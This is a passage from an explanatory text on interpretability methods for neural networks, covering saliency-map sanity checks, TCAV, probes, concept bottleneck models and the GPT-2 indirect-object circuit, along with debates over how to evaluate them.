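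*Grad-CAM* (2016) works with activations deep inside the network instead of pixels. Most image classifiers of the time were convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of activations that are high where the filter finds its pattern. For each feature map Aᵏ in the last convolutional layer, Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over the Z positions in the grid. It uses the averages as weights to add the feature maps together:

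αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ, and heatmap = max(0, Σ αₖAᵏ).

Suppose one feature map is active over a junco's head and has a weight of 2, while another is active over the branch below and has a weight of −1. The weighted sum is positive over the head, so the head is highlighted. The sum is negative over the branch, so the formula sets it to zero. The program then stretches the grid to the size of the photograph, which is why Grad-CAM produces soft blobs.

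People who want sharper pictures often use guided backpropagation, which computes gradients as usual but sets the negative ones to zero at each max(0, …) unit. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the result by the Grad-CAM map.

### Comparing trained and random networks

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether heatmaps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the weights in a trained network's top layer (the one nearest the output) with random numbers, then did the same to each lower layer in turn until every weight was random. At each stage they drew a heatmap for the same image and compared it with the trained network's heatmap. In a variant, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others unchanged. The largest network was Inception v3, trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection. The others were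 small networks trained on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) or pictures of clothes.

In a second test, the researchers randomised the data by shuffling the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 0 might be labelled 7. They trained a network on the shuffled labels until it reproduced more than 95% of them. The network could do this only by memorising the labels, and it did no better than chance on new images. The researchers then compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

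They judged similarity by eye and with several measures. One was rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps put the pixels in the same order of importance, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. They calculated it with and without the signs of the attributions. On photographs they also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of the two maps, and a measure that compares the directions of edges.

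Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed when the weights or labels were randomised. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed, with maps that did not change however much of the network was randomised. Guided backpropagation's maps did change somewhat when the labels were randomised, but they still lit up most of the digit, and a viewer could easily have mistaken them for real explanations. Grad-CAM's pass is not entirely clear-cut, since its SSIM scores on Inception v3 stayed high, close to those of the two methods that failed.

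Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. Their maps still showed the outline of a junco after several layers had been randomised, and the rank correlation with the original maps stayed high when computed on absolute values. When the signs were kept, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

A made-up linear model with three pixels shows how this can happen. The image has brightnesses 4, 1 and 0. If the trained weights are 3, −1 and 2, gradient times input gives 12, −1 and 0. If random weights of −2, 1 and −3 replace them, it gives −8, 1 and 0. Without signs, both maps rank the pixels in the same order, because the image itself is brightest at the first pixel and black at the third. With signs, the order is exactly reversed. (For a linear model and a black baseline, integrated gradients gives the same numbers.)

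If a heatmap survives complete randomisation, it can't be explaining what the network learned. Everything the network learned is in its weights, and the random network has different weights. The two networks share only the photograph and the architecture (the arrangement of layers), so the heatmap must come from those. It would have looked the same if the network had learned to mislabel every junco, so a developer could not use it to discover that mistake. Adebayo and colleagues make the same point about medicine. If explanations stay the same when diagnoses are assigned to CT scans at random, they don't explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

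*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* compares the failing methods to an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness and involves no training. The edge detector's pictures look very similar to those from guided backpropagation. The paper explains why for a simplified network with one convolutional layer, where the gradient at a pixel depends on the filter's weights and on which of the neighbouring max(0, …) units are active. In a uniform patch of the image, those units are all in the same state, so every pixel gets the same gradient. At an edge, their states differ, so the edge stands out even if the weights are random. An edge detector will outline a bird in a photograph, and a viewer who hopes the network relies on the bird will think the outline confirms it.

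### Objections to the test

Several researchers have objected to how Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity, which images they used and the order in which they randomised the layers.

The first reply, from two of the inventors of integrated gradients, concerned measurement. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) were responding to an earlier workshop version, which had found that integrated gradients hardly changed on handwritten digits. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical digit image are black, and with a black baseline, integrated gradients assigns them zero whether the network is trained or random. These shared zeros raise the rank correlation. Two unrelated lists of positive numbers have a correlation above 0.8 if half of their entries are zero in the same places. When Sundararajan and Taly counted only the pixels that weren't black, the correlation fell to about 0.4, roughly what they got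 by multiplying the image by random numbers. When they kept the signs, it fell to zero.

The full version of *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* also reports the drop to zero, so the two sides largely agree about the numbers. The remaining practical problem is that many heatmaps show only the size of each attribution, so a viewer may be unable to tell a trained network's heatmap from a random one's. Sundararajan and Taly recommend showing positive and negative attributions separately, and admit that more work is needed on how people read heatmaps.

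The choice of images may matter even more. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is the only thing in its image. The correct heatmap for a trained network highlights the digit, and a random network may well respond most strongly there too. In that case, the two heatmaps will match even if the method works correctly.

Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which the correct map should differ from a random network's. In one, each image combined two photographs, for example an espresso and a baboon, and the network had to name the object from the first group (the espresso) and ignore the other. Guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs when the network was random but only the espresso when it was trained. In another, the network had to say whether the bottom half of a digit was missing, and the maps again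 differed between the random and trained networks. So guided backpropagation's maps can depend on what the network has learned, although its earlier failure had suggested otherwise. Yona and Greenfeld judged these maps largely by eye, which is a weakness, but they were looking for large differences. They conclude that the test may be so easy to pass that it can't distinguish good methods from bad ones.

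Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, started from a conflict between the randomisation test and a test based on blurring. They blurred the patches that a heatmap ranked highest in each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs and measured how far the class score fell. By this measure, guided backpropagation did much better than plain gradients or integrated gradients, the reverse of its result under randomisation. Several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that some of the same researchers had invented, also did much better than those two.

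They offer two reasons for the conflict. The first is noise. SSIM is lowest when two maps are unrelated, so a method that outputs random speckle will get an excellent score. Plain gradients in deep networks are known to be noisy, which may partly explain why they do so well.

The second reason is the order of randomisation. While only the top layers are random, the lower layers still have their trained weights. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of lake, the layers above can't either, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark both before and after the top layers are randomised. Strong activations in the lower layers also tend to dominate the response of the next layer, even when its weights are random. Suppose two equally large groups of activations feed into a unit, one at least ten times as strong as the other. By a formula that Binder and colleagues prove, the chance that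 both groups push the unit up and the weaker one pushes harder is at most about 3%.

Some networks also have skip connections, which copy activations past a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, its class scores stayed strongly correlated with the originals. The heatmap also hardly changed, which was appropriate because the network's output had hardly changed.

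*Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) shows how much the result of a randomisation test can depend on the procedure. The paper presents a method for explaining how close together a network places two inputs, here a bee and a fly. Randomising only the fourth layer produced a map with a correlation of 0.92 to the original. Cumulative randomisation produced correlations of 0.02 from the top down and −0.18 from the bottom up. A researcher who ran only the single-layer test might have worried about a method that easily passes the other two.

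The blurring test has its own problems, as Binder and colleagues acknowledge. A network may never have seen partly blurred photographs in training, so its score may fall because the image is unfamiliar rather than because the patch was important. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to mathematical axioms partly for this reason. The argument about lower layers also covers only part of the original result. Guided backpropagation's maps still looked the same at the last stage, when the network had no trained weights left. Yona and Greenfeld's explanation, that a random network can also pick out the main object, fits that stage better.

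Despite these objections, the test is still useful for finding failures. If randomising the weights changes a network's outputs but not its heatmaps, the heatmaps for those images don't show what the network learned, and nobody should use them to look for its mistakes. Neither Yona and Greenfeld nor Binder and colleagues dispute this principle. But a failure on ordinary photographs doesn't prove that a heatmap method would fail on every task, and a pass proves very little, since random speckle also passes. Binder and colleagues accept the test as a yes-or-no check but object to using its scores to rank methods.

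Researchers have kept the test and tried to repair it. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two revised versions. One averages over noisy copies of the input to reduce the effect of noise in the maps. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists the test as one measure of how faithful an explanation is to the model.

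### Whether heatmaps help people catch errors

A heatmap could pass all of these tests and still be no use to the person looking at it. *Grad-CAM* reports an encouraging study in which untrained users could tell a stronger network from a weaker one by looking at the heatmaps. But a doctor with one scan and one prediction usually needs to know whether that prediction is right.

*HIVE* (2021) tested that with nearly 1,000 participants. It compared Grad-CAM with three classifiers designed to be easier to understand: BagNet, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. The last two compare parts of an image with examples learned in training, much as Rudin suggests for image models. The explanations made people trust the predictions even when they were wrong, and were not distinct enough for people to tell right predictions from wrong ones.

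The two results are compatible. Someone who sees many heatmaps from two networks may notice that one network's heatmaps often highlight the background. A single prediction allows no such comparison, and a heatmap that highlights the animal looks reassuring whether or not the network has named the animal correctly. *HIVE* is stronger evidence about checking individual predictions, because it tested that directly and because *Grad-CAM* was evaluating its own method. *HIVE* also gives reason to doubt that readable image models will solve the problem by themselves. However, its participants were not radiologists reading scans, and experts might learn more from a heatmap or be misled by it in different ways.

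### What a heatmap leaves open

At best, a heatmap shows where small changes to an image would affect the model's output. Like the attributions for the refused loan, it may not predict the effect of larger changes.

Yona and Greenfeld's espresso example is close to the ideal case, because they built the task so that only one half of the picture mattered, and the heatmap highlighted that half. Yet the heatmap doesn't show whether the network responded to the cup, the colour of the coffee or the round rim, or what it did with that information. Two networks could produce the same heatmap for quite different reasons, and one of them might fail when the coffee is in a glass. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, call this general problem sensitivity without mechanism. To learn which features the network detected in those pixels, a researcher has to look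 at its activations.

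## Stripes and zebras: explaining a classifier by human concepts

The best-known concept-based explanation method is Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). It can measure, for example, how sensitive a network's score for "zebra" is to stripes.

### From a pile of pictures to a score

To find out whether stripes affect a network's zebra score, an analyst collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs. She runs both sets through the network and records the activations at one layer. She then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The classifier's boundary is flat, and the direction at right angles to it, pointing towards the striped side, is the concept activation vector.

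The analyst then takes real zebra photographs and measures how the zebra score changes when their activations move a tiny step along the vector. For a photograph x, this sensitivity is

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v.

Here f(x) is the list of activations, h computes the zebra score from them, and v is the vector, scaled to length 1. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S(x) is above zero.

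Suppose the layer has only two activations and the stripe vector is (0.8, 0.6). For one zebra photograph, the gradient of the zebra score is (2, −1), so S = 0.8 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 1, and a small step towards stripes raises the score. For a second photograph, the gradient is (0.5, −1), so S = −0.2, and the same step lowers the score. If S is positive for 85 of 100 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.85.

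A score of 0.85 means very little on its own, because a linear classifier will find some boundary between any two sets of pictures, even random ones. The resulting vector might be (1, 0), which makes S positive for both of these zebras, so a meaningless vector scores higher than the stripes vector. If the gradients for most zebra photographs are similar, a random vector will often score close to 1 or 0. Over many random vectors, the scores should average about 0.5, because each vector is as likely to point in one direction as in the opposite one.

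Kim and colleagues therefore train the stripe vector repeatedly, typically 500 times, with a new batch of random pictures each time. They keep the concept only if a t-test shows that its average score differs from 0.5. In one layer of GoogLeNet, a widely used image classifier, dots scored high for zebras but failed the test. Among the concepts that passed, stripes always ranked as the most important.

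### What TCAV found

Many of the results for GoogLeNet and Inception v3 were unsurprising, such as the relevance of red to fire engines and of Siberian huskies to dogsleds. Others showed unwelcome associations, although nobody had trained the networks to recognise gender or race. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and the scores confirmed an earlier finding that linked ping-pong balls to a particular race.

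To check TCAV against a known answer, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into the image. They varied how often the captions were wrong. They then removed the captions and measured accuracy, which showed how much each network had relied on the picture. For cabs, all four relied mainly on the picture. For cucumbers, some relied more on the caption. The TCAV scores closely followed this pattern.

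The researchers also showed heatmaps from two of these networks to 50 people, who had to judge whether the picture or the caption mattered more. They were right 52% of the time, about what guessing would achieve, and were as confident when wrong as when right. The comparison with TCAV isn't quite even, because the participants had to interpret coloured pixels by eye, whereas TCAV gives a number for each of the two concepts the researchers had already chosen.

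TCAV was also useful for a medical network that graded diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. The network often graded mild cases (level 1) as moderate (level 2). TCAV showed that the network's level 1 score was sensitive to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with level 2. A doctor who saw this said she would like to tell the model to give these aneurysms less weight at level 1.

A concept in TCAV is whatever the example pictures have in common, which may not be what the analyst had in mind. When Kim and colleagues used a "CEO" vector to sort pictures of stripes, the top three were pinstripes, presumably because of the suits in the CEO pictures.

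### Why the score can be unstable

The random pictures also affect the result. *Concept activation vectors* (2025) calls the choice of pictures "rather arbitrary" and describes an attack that can push the TCAV score towards 0 or 1.

More pictures don't always help, as Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) explain in *α-TCAV*. Suppose the zebra score doesn't depend on grass. In the two-activation layer, the gradient might be (2, 0) for every zebra, and an ideal grass vector would be (0, 1), so that S = 0. But the analyst has a limited sample, so her vector will be slightly off, perhaps close to (0.01, 1) or (−0.01, 1). The first gives S = 0.02 for every zebra and a TCAV score of 1, while the second gives S = −0.02 and a score of 0. More pictures make the error smaller, but its sign still depends on chance.

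Averaging over many runs brings the score back towards 0.5. But an analyst with a fixed number of pictures must divide them into smaller batches, and each batch gives a noisier vector. Schnoor and colleagues prefer to use all the pictures for one vector and replace the yes-or-no count with a smooth one, in which a sensitivity near zero counts as about one half.

*Explaining Explainability* (2024) warns that a concept may get a positive score only because its representation in the network is entangled with another concept's. It recommends checking related concepts against each other and making vectors for several layers, since different layers can represent different aspects of the same concept.

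### Readable but unused

TCAV's linear classifier is an example of a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read a property off a model's activations. The main weakness of probes is that they can detect a property the model doesn't use. In the grass example, a probe could pick out grassy photographs perfectly from the second activation, even though that activation has no effect on the zebra score. Yet many studies rely on a probe's accuracy alone to conclude that a model represents a property such as grass or grammar. TCAV at least also measures how sensitive the model's score is to the concept.

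A probe can also be accurate because the probe itself has learned the task. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech, using activations from the language model ELMo. For comparison, they gave every distinct word a random label and trained the same kinds of probe to predict it. Knowledge of grammar doesn't help with random labels, so the probe has to memorise them.

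| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Difference (selectivity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear classifier | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |

The neural network could learn almost any labelling of the words, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo. The linear probe's result is better evidence, though it also memorised a good deal. The comparison also affects which layer seems to represent grammar best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may make it easier to identify individual words.

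*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption behind control tasks that only the probe can account for success on random labels. It found that its own kind of probe looked the least selective by this measure, while its other experiments suggested the opposite. Researchers still use control tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts them to check that its probes detect more than an activation's position in a chain of reasoning.

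Control tasks don't show whether the model uses the property. To learn that, researchers have to change the activations and see what happens to the output. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) notes that newer methods, including sparse autoencoders, have drawn the same criticism as probes, that they lack causal evidence.

### Making the model go through the concepts

Developers can also build a model that has to use the concepts. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, divide a network into two parts. The first part, g, predicts a list of human concepts from the input x. The second part, f, computes the output from that list alone, so the prediction is f(g(x)). The training data must include labels for the concepts as well as the right answers.

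"Concept Bottleneck Models" tests this approach on knee X-rays, with ten concepts that radiologists use to grade arthritis, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. On a scale from 0 to 3, the typical error was 0.42 for the best bottleneck models and 0.44 for an ordinary network. On photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour, the best bottleneck model was wrong 19.9% of the time and the ordinary network 17.5%.

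An expert can correct such a model. Suppose it computes the arthritis grade as narrowing + 2 × spurs. For an X-ray scored 1 for narrowing and 0.8 for spurs, the grade is 2.6. A radiologist who sees that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image can set the spurs score to 0, which lowers the grade to 1.

Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by filling in the true values from the dataset. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Real radiologists would sometimes make mistakes or choose the wrong concepts to correct, so this result is probably closer to the best case. As with the refused loan, the corrections show only how the model behaves. Lowering the model's value for swelling may lower the predicted grade, but reducing the patient's swelling wouldn't necessarily treat the arthritis.

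### Information that leaks through

The concept values can carry information unrelated to their names. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, using a set of handwritten digits that contained no 4s or 5s. They trained the first part of a bottleneck model to output two probabilities, that the digit was a 4 and that it was a 5, though the right answer to both was always no. They then trained the second part to decide from these two numbers whether the digit was odd or even. It reached 69% accuracy, when it should have done no better than 50%.

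The probabilities were useful because they were not exactly zero. A 9 might get a slightly higher probability of being a 4 than a 0 does, because it looks more like a 4. The second part of the model can learn to use such differences, which researchers call leakage. Someone who relied on the concept names would wrongly conclude that the model tells odd from even by checking for 4s and 5s.

One remedy is to round every concept value to 0 or 1. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) did this on artificial data whose concepts were irrelevant to the task, and accuracy fell to about 50%, as it should. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even rounded values can carry extra information if there are enough of them. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) identifies the underlying problem: training makes each internal value predict its concept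 but doesn't limit what else the value encodes.

Leakage also undermines correction by experts. If a value of 0.8 for bone spurs also encodes useful information about the rest of the knee, replacing it with the true value erases that information. This may have happened in a model that Koh and colleagues trained with too much emphasis on the final grade. Its concept values matched the real concepts less well, and correcting them made its predictions slightly worse.

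### Letting the network supply the concepts

All of these methods need someone to choose the concepts in advance. An analyst who tests stripes, dots and grass won't discover that the network relies on something she never thought of. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) presents ACE, a method that finds the concepts automatically. It cuts about 50 pictures of one class into patches of various sizes, runs the patches through the network and groups those with similar activations. After discarding the outliers, it gives each group a TCAV score.

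For basketball pictures, the most important group of patches showed the players' jerseys rather than the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues found jerseys in 48 of the 50 training photographs they checked. They also pasted patches from a class's four most important groups at random onto a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes they tested, the network still named the right class more than 80% of the time, so it could recognize a zebra from jumbled patches of its skin.

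*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) takes a similar approach but allows a patch to contain several concepts at once. It approximates each patch's activations as a weighted sum of a few recurring patterns, with no negative weights (sparse autoencoders solve a closely related problem). If a pattern is hard to interpret, *CRAFT* breaks it into smaller ones using an earlier layer.

CRAFT also replaces TCAV's sensitivities, because gradients are noisy in large networks, particularly far from the output. Instead, it varies the amounts of the concepts and measures how much of the resulting variation in the output each concept accounts for. In one example, a network labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as "shovel". The two most influential concepts were dirt and what looked like ski trousers, which people often wear to shovel snow. With CRAFT's explanations, people predicted a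 network's outputs significantly better in two of three test scenarios.

However, these methods don't name the groups of patches they find, so someone still has to say what each group shows. Ghorbani and colleagues asked 30 people to describe each group in one word. On average, 56% gave the most common word or a synonym. For one group, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". The difference matters because a network that detects faces may miss a person who has turned away.

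### A bottleneck made from the network's own concepts

De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), at the Polytechnic University of Milan and MIT, combine automatic concept discovery with a bottleneck in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*. They start with a trained black box and use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the black box's activations using a few items from a large learned dictionary. GPT-4.1, a language model that accepts images, names each item based on ten pictures that activate it and ten that don't. It then labels up to about 1,000 pictures by whether the named concept is present. The researchers use these labels to train a layer that predicts the concepts, and they train a linear classifier to predict the class from those concepts.

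They adjust the classifier until, on average, five concepts account for 95% of the total contribution to a class's score, though a particular prediction may draw on more than five. The table compares the classifier's accuracy at that setting with that of the original black box and the best earlier bottleneck method they tested.

| Task | Black box | De Santis and colleagues | Best earlier method |
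|---|---|---|---|
| 200 bird species | 76.7% | 73.7% | 69.1% |
| 7 kinds of skin lesion | 79.4% | 72.8% | 64.6% |
| 1,000 ImageNet classes | 76.2% | 72.2% | 62.2% |

This is a clear improvement on earlier bottlenecks, but losing almost seven points on skin lesions would matter in a clinic. In return, a doctor could inspect the concepts behind a mistake. In one case, the model wrongly detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests" and predicted a skin cancer. Setting that concept to zero gave the right diagnosis.

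Keeping the number of concepts small also limits leakage. De Santis and colleagues tried random words as concepts for the bird task. The real concepts gave more accurate predictions when about three to five accounted for most of each prediction, but random words did about as well with ten or more. Even with few concepts, predictions based on random words were far more accurate than chance, so some information was still leaking. A doctor should therefore be wary of a long list of plausible medical terms, even if the model that uses them is accurate.

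The concept names are less certain than the accuracy figures. De Santis and colleagues treat each name as a hypothesis about what the autoencoder has found, so they train a new layer on GPT-4.1's labels instead of using the autoencoder's output directly. Some of the minor concepts for harmless moles referred to skin tone, probably because GPT-4.1 overinterpreted the highlighting around the moles. The final step is readable, but the layers that detect the concepts are still a black box. There is no systematic way to check that they respond to "ovoid nests" and not to something that tends to appear alongside them.

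Automatic naming can also make concepts look more sensible than they are. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) has a language model score the named concepts and drops those with low scores, including ones that describe the background. This may produce a better classifier, but it would be a bad way to explain the original network, because it would hide any reliance on the background.

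## The circuit GPT-2 uses to complete a sentence with the right name

With TCAV, an analyst can find out that a network's zebra score depends on stripes, but not how the network gets from stripes to "zebra". Mechanistic interpretability tries to find the steps in between. One of its best-known results comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary". Researchers call the task indirect object identification, because Mary is the indirect object, the person who receives the drink.

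### Attention heads and the score

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary by how likely it is to come next. GPT-2 small keeps a long list of numbers for each token of the input, and each of its 12 layers adds to the numbers in every list. Each layer has 12 components called attention heads, 144 in all, which carry information from one token's list to another's. At each token, a head gives weights to that token and the earlier ones, and mostly copies information from those with the highest weights. Researchers say that the head attends to them. Each layer also has an MLP, a small network that works on each token's list separately.

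Wang and colleagues measured success by the logit difference, which is the logit, or score, for the right name ("Mary") minus the logit for the wrong one ("John"). It averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences, which they made by putting random names, places and objects into 15 templates. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. The right name scored higher in 99.3% of the sentences.

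### Patching activations and paths

One way to learn what a head does is activation patching, which replaces the head's output with its output on another sentence to see what changes. Wang and colleagues altered sentences so that the other name became the right answer, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", which should end with "John". They recorded the outputs of four heads, in the eighth and ninth layers, on the altered sentences. They then ran the model on the original sentences, substituted the recorded outputs, and let the later layers run as usual. The average logit difference between the right name and the wrong one went from 3.55 to −3.16. The model now favored the wrong name almost as strongly as it had favored the right one, so these four heads must carry much of the information about which name to avoid.

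A patched head can affect every later part of the network, so activation patching doesn't show which later heads used the information. Path patching isolates the connection between one head, the sender, and a chosen receiver. It needs a second sentence with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to", which has no repeated name and no right answer. To test whether a head affects the output directly, the researcher does the following:

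1. Run the model on both sentences and store the output of every head.
2. Run it on the original sentence again with every head fixed at its stored output, except the sender, which gets its output from the three-name sentence.
3. Record the value that the receiver takes in this run. Here the receiver is the final list of numbers, from which the model computes its scores.
4. Run the original sentence a last time with the recorded value in the receiver, let everything after it run as usual, and measure the logit difference.

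Because the other heads can't change in the second step, the sender's influence can't travel through them. A large fall in the logit difference means the direct path was raising the logit for "Mary" relative to the logit for "John". Wang and colleagues averaged the result over more than 200 pairs of sentences for each test. After finding the heads that affect the output directly, they made those heads the receivers, looked for the heads that influence them, and worked backwards towards the first layers.

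### Twenty-six heads in seven classes

The result was a circuit, a part of the network responsible for some behaviour. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, call the search for circuits the leading task of mechanistic interpretability. Wang and colleagues sorted the 26 heads in this circuit into seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Record at "went" that the word before it was "John" |
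| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first |
| Induction heads | 4 | Attend from the second "John" to "went", the word after the first |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Attend from the final "to" to the second "John", and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | Attend from the final "to" to "Mary", and raise her score |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
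| Backup name movers | 8 | Take over from the name movers if someone disables them |

(One duplicate-token head and two induction heads show their pattern only weakly.) Together the heads carry out a simple algorithm that finds the names, discards the one that appears twice, and outputs the remaining one.

Several experiments support these descriptions. The name movers give the right name an average attention weight of 0.59. To check that they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues calculated what each would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers are less sure why the negative name movers exist, but they guess that these heads make the model less confident and so reduce the penalty in training when it is wrong.

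The S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) are the four heads from the patching example, and they work in an unexpected way. They could simply pass on the name "John", but they mostly pass on its position. If the first two names change places ("When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to"), the repeated name is the same but its first position is different. Patching the four heads from such sentences reduced the logit difference to −0.99. Patching them from sentences with unrelated names in the same positions only reduced it to 2.45. The results roughly fit the formula

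logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name.

Each signal counts as 1 if it is right and −1 if it is reversed, and an unrelated name counts as 0. The position information comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Researchers already knew that induction heads help the model predict "went" after "John" if "John went" has appeared earlier in the text. Here they instead seem to act as a pointer to the first "John", though Wang and colleagues did not work out how.

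Surprisingly, when Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over. Four of the eight backups normally behave much like name movers, and the rest do various other things. The cause may be dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. Whatever the cause, a researcher who removes a head and sees little change cannot conclude that the head was doing nothing.

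### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for a circuit. All three use knockouts, which replace a head's output with its average over sentences that contain three unrelated names. This removes the information about which name is repeated but keeps, for example, the information that a name should come next. Let M be the whole model, C the circuit, and F(C) the average logit difference when every head outside C is knocked out.

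Faithfulness requires |F(M) − F(C)| to be small. The difference is 0.46 for the 26-head circuit, so F(C) is 87% of the model's 3.56. This criterion is narrower than faithfulness in the general sense, since a circuit could produce the right outputs by different steps from the model's.

Completeness requires the circuit to include everything that the model uses for the task. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, either of which is enough to find the right name. One of them alone would be faithful, but an explanation that left out the other would be wrong about the model. To test for completeness, the researcher knocks out the same set of heads K in both the circuit and the model and checks that |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| stays small. There are too many possible sets to try them all. The gap was small for random sets and for whole classes of heads, but a search that added heads one at a time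 to widen the gap found values of up to 3.09. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the circuit fails this test, the hardest of those they applied.

Minimality requires every head in the circuit to contribute. For each head v, there should be some set K of other heads in the circuit such that removing v along with K gives a clearly different result from removing K alone, meaning that |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| is large. Every head passed, although some changed the result by only about 1% of the original logit difference.

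Faithfulness was the easiest criterion to satisfy. A 13-head circuit that leaves out the backup heads, the negative name movers and the three weak heads has a gap of 0.1 from the full model, smaller than that of the 26-head circuit. Its omissions show up only when the researcher knocks out more heads. Both circuits also rely on the MLPs, which Wang and colleagues left in place throughout. Without any MLPs after the first layer, the model can't do the task at all, so the 26 attention heads can't be the whole mechanism.

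### The score depends on the knockout

The figure of 87% also depends on how the researcher removes the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, measured the same circuit in several ways. The score was much higher when they knocked out connections between heads instead of whole heads. It tended to be lower when they took the replacement outputs from single three-name sentences instead of averages, and when they knocked out heads at every position in the sentence instead of only at the positions where Wang and colleagues had left them out of the circuit. Some combinations of these choices gave scores above 100%, meaning that the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the whole model does. Others gave scores below zero, meaning that it favours the wrong name. The test that best matches the original hypothesis,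 which specifies both connections and positions, gave a median score well over 100%.

The circuit's score also depends on whether the researcher averages before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the whole model's logit difference is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 2. The averages are equal, so the circuit scores 100%. But if the researcher calculates a percentage for each sentence first, she gets 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues got much higher scores when they calculated the percentages first. They also found that the percentages varied widely between sentences, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands. The circuit therefore resembles the model on average, but not on many individual sentences.

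Replies to this problem start from the observation that the choice of knockout partly defines the task. Setting a head's output to zero removes even the information that a name should come next, so the circuit has to include whatever supplies it. Replacing the output with an average keeps that information, so the circuit only has to choose between names. Miller and colleagues illustrated this with a tiny network other researchers built to run a known program. One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Setting that connection to zero breaks the program, but replacing its value with the value from another input changes nothing. Three automatic methods for finding circuits had appeared to fail on this network, but they recovered the circuit perfectly once Miller and colleagues defined it by the same kind of knockout that the methods used.

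A researcher can therefore defend a score by stating exactly what she removed and why, but scores from different procedures aren't comparable. Scores within a single study can also be odd. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports circuits with faithfulness ranging from 0.07 to 3.48, where 1 is a perfect match.

### Matching an algorithm to a network

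Wang and colleagues found the heads first and interpreted them afterwards. Researchers can also start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed a test for this based on causal abstraction. Under this test, an algorithm explains a network if changing one of the algorithm's variables always has the same effect on the output as making the matching change inside the network. The comparison depends on an alignment, which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) defines as a choice of activations for each variable, together with a rule for translating their values.

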